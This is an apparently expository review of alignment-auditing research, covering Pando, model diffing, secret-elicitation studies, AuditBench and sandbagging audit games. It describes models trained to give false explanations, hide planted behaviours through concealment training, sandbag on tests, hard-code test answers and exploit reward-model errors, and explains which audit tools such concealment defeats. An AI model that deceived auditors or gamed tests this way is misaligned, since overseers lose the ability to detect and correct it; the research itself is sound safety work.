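The useful tools improved the auditor's naming of the right fields much more than its accuracy. Zhong and colleagues measure the naming of fields with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are right with the share of right fields that the auditor named. If the rule uses colour and price and the auditor names price and year, both shares are one half and F1 is 50%. On models trained without explanations, F1 was 61.6% with the bare answers, 73.6% with gradient attribution and 78.4% with relevance patching. For four-field rules, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

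That mismatch arises because knowing the fields is only part of knowing the rule. A four-field tree has sixteen possible paths, and ten answers can cover at most ten of them. An auditor may correctly conclude that price, colour, year and condition all matter and still not know what the model does with a cheap black used car from 2019. Copying the answer of the most similar of the ten cars scored 59.0% on these rules, better than GPT-5.1 did with the bare answers.

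The advantage also depends on the number of queries. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led the bare answers by just over 10 points, both on the models that explained falsely and on those trained without explanations. The gaps narrowed as the number of queries rose towards 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. In this setting, much of the value of internal access is that it saves queries, which matters much more to an auditor who can send only a handful than to one who can send thousands.

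### A bound on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add to a fixed set of queries:

Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) / 2 )

*D* is the record of queries and answers, *V* is the explanation the auditor has elicited, and *W* is the output of the internal tool. *X* is a new input and *Y* is the model's answer to it, yes or no. Acc\* is the best accuracy any predictor could reach on *X* with the information in brackets. *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. The unit here is the nat, and a fair coin flip contains about 0.693 nats.

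The proof starts from a predictor that estimates the probability *p* of a "yes" and picks the likelier answer. It is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. If *W* changes the estimate from *p* to *p′*, accuracy can rise by at most the average of |*p′* − *p*|. Pinsker's inequality limits how large this change can be for a given amount of information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the bound.

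Suppose the best possible gain from a tool is 4.7 percentage points, or 0.047. Rearranging the bound gives *I* ≥ 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats. This is less than one hundredth of the information in a fair coin flip, so a gain that looks useful may need very little information.

A lot of information doesn't guarantee a gain either. Suppose the queries put the probability of "yes" at 0.7, and the tool moves it to 0.9 half the time and to 0.5 the other half. The tool supplies about 0.10 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of up to 23 points. The actual gain is zero, because "yes" is still at least as good a guess as "no" in either case.

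The bound is most useful at zero. If *W* contains nothing about *Y* beyond what the queries and explanation already reveal, an ideal predictor gains nothing from *W*. But the bound describes ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. Extra information never lowers an ideal predictor's accuracy, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but false explanations lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy.

A weak auditor can also gain from a tool that supplies no new information, because the tool may perform computation that the auditor could not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. In the usual mathematical sense, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but decryption helps a reader who can't break the code. They therefore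 define information relative to the predictors an observer can use, and under that definition computation can create information.

The tree-search program in the last row of the table, for example, generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten answers, and lets the rest vote. Its votes contain no information about the model's internals, so the bound puts their maximum gain at zero. Yet an auditor who copied them would gain 3.5 points over GPT-5.1 on the models that give false explanations, almost as much as the 3.7 points from relevance patching.

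This weakens the case that relevance patching succeeded there because it revealed something the queries did not. The program had an unusual advantage, since it was given the fact that the rule was a tree over these ten fields. It trailed relevance patching by about three points on the other two groups of models, and by 5 to 10 points of F1 on naming the fields. The gradients probably do add information about which fields matter, but a few points of accuracy over one language model's reading of ten examples don't establish that on their own.

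The main results also do not test the bound directly, because the bound concerns adding *W* to an auditor that already has *V*, and no auditor in those results received both an elicited explanation and an internal reading. The 79.4% and 81.8% for truthful models therefore allow a comparison of the two sources of help, but they don't show how much relevance patching would add for an auditor that already had an elicited explanation.

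### Information about the field or about the decision

To find out why most internal tools failed, Zhong and colleagues took 80 car-buying models trained without explanations and examined the scores each tool gave to the five two-valued fields. They split the variation in those scores into parts. One part depends on which field it is, regardless of the model, and another on the field's value in that input. A third depends on whether the model's rule uses the field, which is all the auditor needs to know.

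| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by activity and rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores comes from the field's name, because some words score higher than others whatever rule the model has learned. The SAE readings have a similar problem. For one model whose rule was to buy used cars, they included features described as "describing condition", but also features for BMWs and car safety. All of these can be active just because the advertisement mentions them, so an auditor can't tell from the list which ones affect the decision.

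A second test covered all ten fields. For each field, it paired a score from a model whose rule uses the field with a score from a model whose rule doesn't. Relevance patching scored the model that uses the field higher in about 90% of pairs, averaged over the fields, and gradient attribution did so in about 85%. The logit lens and every SAE variant did so in about 50%, which is chance level.

This explains the logit lens result well but leaves more doubt about SAEs. The analysis computed a field's SAE score using only features whose automatically written descriptions mention that field, and hardly any of the features ranked by gradient had such a description. The features might track the decision but have descriptions that nobody would connect with cars.

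The SAEs had also been trained on the original Gemma model, not on the fine-tuned ones. In the recap of *Pando*, its developer says the main reasons were cost and keeping the comparison fair. Another concern was that training SAEs on the task would leak extra examples to the auditor.

The logit lens looks slightly better in one follow-up, where Zhong and colleagues retrained some car-buying models on one part general web text to four parts task data. It scored 82.8%, against 78.4% for the bare answers. They conclude that mixing in web text doesn't significantly help, which is reasonable with 60 models, but the 4.4-point gap seems worth a larger test.

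### What equal budgets leave out

Pando's auditors can't choose their queries. This makes the comparison clean, because no auditor can win by picking better inputs, but it also rules out one of the best query-only techniques, which is to change a single field, such as a car's colour, and see whether the answer flips. Zhong and colleagues used this technique to establish which fields each model depends on. They varied one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time.

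With enough chosen queries, a query-only method would recover the right fields almost by definition. Gradient attribution approximates that result from ten inputs. Its lead over the bare answers is measured against an auditor who can only observe, and it could shrink a lot against one who can choose the queries. Zhong and colleagues name this kind of adaptive querying as a natural next step.

A coding agent, Claude Code, tried to build a better auditor from the same ten inputs. It tested 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best variant scored 82.7% on car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. On models that explain falsely, it scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7%. Part of the improvement came from searching for simple rules that fit the ten answers, which needs no internal access once the program has the fields to try. The agent also tried SAE features, attention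 weights and probes, but discarded them.

Another reason for caution is that the models have only two billion parameters, and real behaviours rarely follow a rule over ten labelled fields. Each field also corresponds to a few specific words in the input, which particularly suits gradient attribution. A preference for flattering the user, by contrast, might depend on tone across a whole conversation, with no single word to score. For these reasons, the developer trusts the negative results in *Pando* more than the positive ones. That is sensible for gradients, but for the other tools, failure on small models with off-the-shelf SAEs is weaker evidence about what a tuned version could do on a larger model.

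The models trained only on "yes" and "no" don't cleanly represent missing explanations either, because asking them for a reason sometimes yields relevant information, as the developer notes in the recap of *Pando*. This may account for the small gain to 76.4%. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models of this kind to restore general ability, prefilling did not clearly improve. The experimenters also trained models to give the false explanations, so the results don't show how often a model's explanations are false without such training.

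### Baselines that see the same text

Internal tools such as activation oracles can also look better than they are because a second language model works out the answer itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two of these tools on questions such as which currency a country uses. Their baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and the question, but no activations.

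On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly. LIT, a method that trains the second model to answer questions about activations, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes, which involves no training, scored 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary model that saw only this reconstruction did about as well as LIT. The activations may therefore have served mainly as an indirect copy of the input, with the second model supplying the answers from its own knowledge.

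Such tools may still be able to reveal something hidden, but we can't test this with questions about currencies, because anyone who knows the input can answer them. A fair baseline for an activation oracle therefore includes a model that reads the same text without the activations.

### Comparing two models with simple methods

A simple baseline also did well at the more open-ended task of finding how two models differ without knowing in advance what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of analysing the replies when both models in a pair are given the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The more elaborate method runs the replies through a separate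 "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

Both methods are query-only with respect to the models under study, because the SAE is applied only to the reader's activations. The experiment therefore tests whether an interpretability tool improves the analysis when both methods have the same access.

Kempf and colleagues used a language-model judge to check each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the difference appears, and accuracy is the share of those in which it points to the right model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the claim that it gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. A single combined score would make such a rare, reliable difference look much like a common one that barely beats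 chance.

Across three pairs of models, the two methods scored similarly on accuracy and frequency. The simple method gave broader descriptions. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simple method reported the use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simple method detected that the financial-advice model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at detecting specific changes, such as more mathematical notation. The accuracy and frequency scores cover only the differences a method proposed, so they don't measure what it missed.

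The third pair did reveal a miss, because the answer was known. It included a version of the model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal the assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those. They suggest that internal access could plausibly have exposed it. But the experiment used a fixed set of prompts, which query-only methods don't require. An auditor who could ask other questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, might have found the assumption.

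Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* removed that restriction. Its agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, and has up to ten turns to find and check a difference. On subtle planted changes, such as replies about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could query only the changed model. So if an internal tool works by subtracting the original model's activations, the query-only auditor should be able to query the original model too.

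Even this agent missed the gender assumption. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism, whose training had also made its replies shorter and plainer, which is much easier to notice. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it is also a problem for the agent, which was looking for any interesting difference and had many true ones to report before it would reach the planted one.

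## Scoring techniques by whether an auditor finds the planted behaviour

Researchers can score a technique by giving its results to an auditor and checking whether the auditor names the planted behaviour. The score depends on how much of the investigation is left to the auditor. In Cywiński and colleagues' *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a small auditor model given the results of prefilling identified a model's secret assumption about its user's gender 95% of the time. In Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench, an AI agent that could prefill replies found planted behaviours no more often than it did with plain chat. Cywiński and colleagues chose the prefill's wording themselves, and their auditor knew that the answer was either "male" or "female". The AuditBench agent had to choose its own wording without knowing whether the behaviour concerned flattery, computer code or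 Russia.

### Three kinds of secret and one guess

Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models. The Taboo models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word never appears in their training data, so they must infer it from the hints they learn to give. The side-constraint model receives an ordinary question and a second instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model answers the question and follows the encoded instruction but refuses to reveal it. The user-gender models answer as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender.

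Before testing any technique, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked each Taboo model to choose a word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the planted word. They gave the side-constraint model 20 encoded instructions unseen in training. The user-gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. In every family, the trained models did far better than the original models, and about as well as original models given the secret in their prompt.

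The auditor was deliberately smaller than the model under study, because real auditors may have to examine systems more capable than any model available to them. In each trial it received one prompt, one reply and the output of one technique. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it made one guess at the word or the gender. For the model with the encoded instruction, it made five guesses, and GPT-4 rated the best one for similarity to the true instruction. The percentages for that model are therefore average ratings, a more lenient measure than success rates.

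Some of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on what to eat before a run. The auditor guessed the secret word 42.1% of the time from the prompt and reply alone, and 84.0% of the time with a list of 100 words from the logit lens. For gender, the auditor was right 51.8% of the time from the prompt and reply, barely better than chance, and 85.4% of the time with descriptions of the active SAE features.

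To check that these gains came from the secret, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had no secret. The logit lens lowered success on guessing the secret word to 19.4%, and the SAE descriptions left success on guessing gender at 50.0%. The readings helped slightly only on encoded instructions, where the best one raised the rating from 23.7% to 27.4%, because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64.

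The fall from 42.1% to 19.4% also shows how heavily the auditor relied on the readings. Its instructions said that the listed words often included "the exact secret word itself". That was true of the trained models, but it cannot be guaranteed for an unfamiliar one.

### Demanding the secret outright

The other prompts demanded the secret directly, for example by claiming that the game was over or that a developer needed the word for debugging. The table gives the auditor's scores in percent. Each row after the first adds one technique to the prompt and reply.

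| Technique | Secret word | Encoded instruction (similarity) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Random noise added to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Many examples of assistants giving away secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
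| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User-turn sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The two query-only techniques at the bottom of the table did best on all three secrets, though no technique worked well on the secret word. The 96% on the encoded instruction shows that prefilling overcomes a refusal, but it is weak evidence that prefilling can extract a secret that exists only in the weights. The instruction is in the prompt, so anyone with a Base64 decoder could read it without querying the model. Cywiński and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by choosing an auditor that could not decode Base64. The gender result is better evidence of extraction, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

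The wording of the prefill mattered a great deal. Of ten prefills tried on separate validation questions, the best was right 88% of the time, the runner-up 71%, and the worst 45%, which is below chance. Only the best was kept, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer could not have picked it this way. The internal tools had a similar advantage, since their settings also came from tests on models with known secrets.

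The choice of prompt can determine whether an internal tool has anything to read. For the secret word, the logit lens scored 84.0% on ordinary prompts but 4.1% on direct ones, where the model refused. To hint at a secret word like "gold", the model must represent it in some form, but it can refuse without doing so, so the tool may have little to find. Gender readings held up, at 85.4% on ordinary prompts and 87.0% on direct ones. Those readings came from words like "I" and "my" in the user's message, where the model may represent the user's gender whether or not it goes on to refuse.

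Prefilling failed on the secret word for a different reason. The Taboo model seldom refused after a prefill, but it completed the sentence with a wrong word, often "secret". Occasionally it gave the secret word in another language, so Cywiński and colleagues tried asking for the word in 20 different languages. That didn't work by itself, but success rose sharply when they combined it with a prefill. They suspect that training had suppressed the particular English word but not its translations. The low scores in the table therefore don't mean that queries could not elicit the secret word, since a small change to the query was enough to do so.

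### The same secret word under different scoring rules

An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 Taboo models, each of which gives hints about its own secret word. Another language model read the hints and guessed the word. Its single guesses were right 54.5% of the time. When it made ten guesses, at least one was right for 95% of the models.

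The logit lens was right in 16.5% of single guesses and found 35% of the words within ten guesses. When it could name five words for each of ten replies, up to 50 guesses in all, it found 75%. These are all reasonable ways to report the result, but a reader who compares 75% with 54.5% would choose the wrong technique as the better one.

The logit lens did worse than guessing from the hints alone in that study, but about twice as well in the later one. The later auditor saw both the hint and a long list of words, so it could discard nonsense and pick the word that fitted the hint, whereas the earlier test took the words with the highest average probability. The later auditor was also a smaller model and worse at guessing from hints alone, which left more room for improvement. The audited models also differed. A first draft of the later paper reported unrealistically good results for internal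 methods on Taboo because the training data did not yet include unrelated chats.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the models over several turns. A one-guess test can't measure that because the auditor can't ask follow-up questions.

### An agent that runs the whole audit

In AuditBench, an agent carries out the whole investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, ranging from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI system with that behaviour.

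Separate copies of each version then went through two kinds of concealment training. An automated process extracted confessions from a model playing the same role, and another model rewrote them to remove the admissions. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the rewritten replies. With Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), it also learns to avoid the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

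Concealment training reduced confessions most in the models trained on documents. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 summary, these models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training with KTO and about 2% afterwards. The rate for the models trained on conversations fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always send messages, set instructions and hold conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten predictions. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether any prediction captured the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on every target model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

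One configuration was plain chat. Four added a query-only tool, and five added an internal tool. The last three used scaffolded tools, in which a second copy of Haiku wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results. The agent could give that copy a hint about what to explore.

| Configuration | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded raw-text continuation | 58.0% |
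| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or raw-text continuation, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an audit by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Three things changed at once between the scaffolded and unscaffolded versions. The scaffolded agent got far more queries, because one short request covered up to 100 inputs and tool outputs didn't count towards its 25,000 tokens. Its helper had advice on which kinds of prefill and raw text tend to work. The helper's instructions also included the clue that the behaviour related to "general worries we might have about AI safety and alignment", while the agent's own instructions included only a much looser version.

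None of the 13 configurations was a scaffolded version of plain chat, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from volume alone. They show that query-only access can achieve far more than a small agent gets from it unaided, but they don't show that prefilling or user-turn sampling caused the improvement.

### The averages hide four different tests

Internal tools helped with only one of the four types of model. The table compares their average with plain chat.

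| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Average of the five internal tools, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | SFT | within 1 point of each other, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Activation oracles and steering towards the model's prefilled replies were the strongest internal tools. On the models trained with documents and SFT, both beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

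The success of the best query-only tool also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Scaffolded raw-text continuation found 86.6% of behaviours in models trained on documents with SFT, and 82.6% in those with KTO. Its overall average of 58.0% implies that it found only about 31% in the models trained on conversations. This difference is plausible because a model trained on descriptions of a behaviour may reproduce them when asked to continue a document. A behaviour that appears by accident in ordinary chat training may never have been described in any document.

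On the hardest type of model, which was trained on conversations with KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which type is most like a future commercial model. The 58.0% figure is therefore a fair summary of results on the benchmark, but it doesn't reliably predict results on an unfamiliar model.

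### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals strong evidence but doesn't help the agent. To measure what a tool reveals, they ran it without the agent and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of the true behaviour and the tool's outputs, one at a time. Sonnet judged whether each output would have pointed an auditor towards that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why the agent often failed to benefit from such evidence.

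Agents underuse the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs where raw-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in the document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version found these in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

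Noisy results also draw agents away from better strategies. Petri's standard scenarios focus on high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read its summaries sent about a third as many test messages as the plain-chat agent, and half of them used those messages to check ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Access to Petri raised the number of runs that found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that found excessive concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent spent its effort following them up.

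Finally, agents may see the evidence and miss what it means. One model writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE tool listed a directly relevant feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coded answers. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

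Some of this gap comes from the way the evidence is scored. Once you know that a model fakes solutions to programming tests, a feature about programming formats seems an obvious clue, but an agent that doesn't know this sees only one feature in a long list. Sheshadri and colleagues recognise that it's easier to match evidence to a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour. Part of the gap would therefore remain even with a perfect agent.

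In a May 2026 post, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, two ways of scoring the same tool would lead to opposite conclusions about whether to rely on it. The tool describes activations in words. One score measures whether a language model can guess the behaviour from the descriptions, and the other measures whether a judge who knows the behaviour finds strong evidence in them. For a model that writes exploitable reward functions, the guessing score was 0 and the evidence score was 0.34. KTO training defeated the tool almost completely by the guessing score, but the evidence score held up.

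### Two behaviours that plain chat missed

In one AuditBench case, SAE features helped an agent find a planted behaviour by suggesting a topic to ask about. The behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. In the version of the model trained on documents with SFT, the plain-chat agent found it in 1 of 16 runs, while an agent with SAE features found it in 8. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

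This is the clearest success for SAEs in the study, but activation oracles worked in 14 of 16 runs on the same model, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded raw-text continuation each worked in 15. The agent only needed the idea of asking about regulation, which several tools could suggest. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, including the filter that decides which SAE features the agent sees. The SAE result would be more convincing on a model not used for tuning.

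The other behaviour is contextual optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The plain-chat agent rarely found this, and no internal tool helped. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with SFT concealment. When the model wrote the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this, compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and saw the favouritism.

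The internal tools may have failed because they were run on unsuitable prompts. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle results all came from 50 fixed questions such as "What are you not allowed to say?" Nothing in such a question suggests that the user is an Anthropic researcher, so it may never trigger the behaviour. Similarly, the Taboo models' secret word was much harder to read when they refused than when they gave a hint. An agent that could choose its own prompts for the internal tools might do much better.

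User-turn sampling revealed the trigger because the model had learned to associate its role with users from Anthropic. A model is likely to learn that association when someone has written thousands of examples around such users. If it had picked up the same favouritism from a handful of scattered conversations, its simulated users might never mention their employer, and sampling would miss the trigger.

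### What the success rate counts

Success is fairly easy because the agent can make ten predictions per run. Its instructions encourage it to submit close to ten, and wrong predictions aren't penalised. Five of the 14 planted behaviours are well-known chatbot faults: flattery, agreeing with mistaken users, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment and hard-coding test answers. If the judge accepted them, an agent that submitted these five every time could score about 36% without sending any messages, which is close to the 35.5% that plain chat scored.

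The agent wasn't simply submitting such a list, since it reported deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. But every configuration had some access to the model, so we can't tell how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing.

A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark had asked the team why plain chat did so well despite the concealment training, and relayed three reasons. Allowing ten guesses set a low bar. The training worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, which raised plain chat's average. It's also hard to train a model to hide something from every new kind of question. For example, a model that flatters everyone will do so in ordinary conversation, whatever it says when asked about flattery.

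Using a language model as the judge makes it practical to score nearly 12,000 runs, but it also makes the results depend on how strict the judge is. Its instructions require a prediction to capture the core of the behaviour and exclude vague observations. For contextual optimism, "the model is too positive" might describe what the agent saw, but it leaves out the trigger. Whether that counts is a matter of judgement, and a slightly stricter or looser judge could change the score for every behaviour with a narrow trigger.

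The scores also depend on the investigator. When Claude Haiku 4.5 underuses a tool or writes weak prefills, the result reflects its own limitations rather than the tool's. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to help less as agents improve. It is less clear whether a stronger agent would change how the internal and query-only tools rank, because it could both ask better questions and make better use of a list of features.

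Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama model's faults. An agent that correctly reports one of these faults gets no credit if it isn't the planted behaviour. If the original model already flatters users to some extent, an agent may also get credit for noticing flattery that wasn't planted.

AuditBench reports that every trained Llama model shows its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. This doesn't overturn the main AuditBench results, which use the Llama models,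 but methods scored on the Qwen models may be tested on behaviours that barely appear.

Training errors can also affect the scores. After the first release, a scan of the agent's transcripts showed that some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own reply. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target. This was a particular concern for user-turn sampling, which relies on the model writing such messages. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were false positives. The success rate for plain chat went from about 37% in the first release to 35.5%.

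Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The agent was told this and instructed to keep looking even if it felt certain it had succeeded. Honesty steering prompted false confessions, which therefore lowered its score only by wasting the agent's time. In a real audit, those confessions could have led to an accusation against a harmless model.

### Do the results count against internal tools?

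The concealment training in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper targeted only attacks that use queries. One commenter on their announcement had therefore expected internal tools to keep their advantage, and had even thought the test would be slightly unfair to query-only tools. But the training weakened both kinds of tool about equally, and internal tools mostly did not outperform query-only ones. The commenter saw this as significant evidence against using current interpretability methods for auditing, and was surprised that the paper did not discuss it.

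Another commenter agreed but argued more narrowly that the results count against the tools tested and against the idea that the field has made much progress, but that researchers have explored only a small part of what internal access allows. This reply is reasonable, though it would be easy to repeat after every negative result. It would be more convincing if the commenter predicted which internal tool should win, and on which models.

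AuditBench gives some support to both views. Internal tools did worse than query-only tools even on narrowly trained models, which should be easier to interpret. But the scaffolded query-only tools could run hundreds of inputs chosen to follow up a suspicion, while most of the internal tools were limited to 50 fixed questions. The results therefore show that an auditor with a limited budget should start with varied queries. They are weaker evidence about how well the same agent would do if it could also choose where to apply the internal tools.

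Researchers also disagree about whether to score auditing this way at all. Marks, who co-wrote AuditBench, argued for measuring progress in auditing quantitatively in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new models and concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Success rates are still useful, since without them nobody would have known that the AuditBench agent gained nothing from unscaffolded prefilling. But a benchmark can only include behaviours that its builders have thought of, and a technique that revealed a new kind of fault in one of these models would be marked wrong.

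## Running blind investigations with harmless decoys

Unlike the agent in Anthropic's AuditBench, a real auditor may have to conclude that a model is harmless. Blind auditing games test whether researchers can do this. A red team trains the models, and a blue team that doesn't know the answers has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with them.

### Who knows what

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a game with the research organisation FAR.AI. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set out its rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The red team delivered five models. Some sandbagged, meaning they hid their ability in tests, and the rest were decoys. The blue team had to say which were which. Each team had three or four people, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the result.

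The blue team had the models' weights and could change any input, but knew nothing about how the red team had trained the models. They were not allowed to try to identify the public models the red team had started from, because they could then have compared scores before and after training. They had to report any leak. They were also not allowed to compare the suspects with one another, since a real evaluator may have only one model to examine. For comparison, they had one small model they knew was harmless.

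The blue team could prepare its methods in advance, and its time limit began when it received the models. At the end, the team gave a probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every decoy. For each accusation, it also had to submit evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Without this evidence requirement, a lucky guess would count in favour of the team's method.

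Blinding matters because people read evidence differently once they know the answer. An investigator who knows that one of five travel assistants favours the Alder will see a clue in its remark that a hotel is "close to the station", and will pass over the same remark from the other four. Because she knows the answer, she can also keep adjusting many small choices, such as which prompts to try, which layer to read and when to stop, until the method appears to work.

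Blinding also means each person can play only once, since they can't forget the answer. Auditors differ in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as near-impossible. Taylor and Bloom, who helped run the AISI game, found it burdensome to keep secrets within one group of colleagues. They would probably run such a game again only with outsiders on one side.

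A simpler design is to give the blue team two nearly identical models and ask which one is compromised. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers and language models in *Who's the Evil Twin?*. On language models, effective audits needed hints from the red team about where to look, according to the conference abstract, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. Because picking the wrong twin means both missing the compromised model and flagging the good one, the test can't show whether a method tends to miss faults or to report faults that don't exist.

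### A model trained to exploit its graders' errors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier game with one model and four blue teams. Developers often train chatbots to give replies that score highly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement but makes mistakes. Anthropic's red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for omelettes.

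The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on synthetic documents describing all 52 errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five. The model exploited those five as well, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only learned 47 separate habits. Anthropic concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

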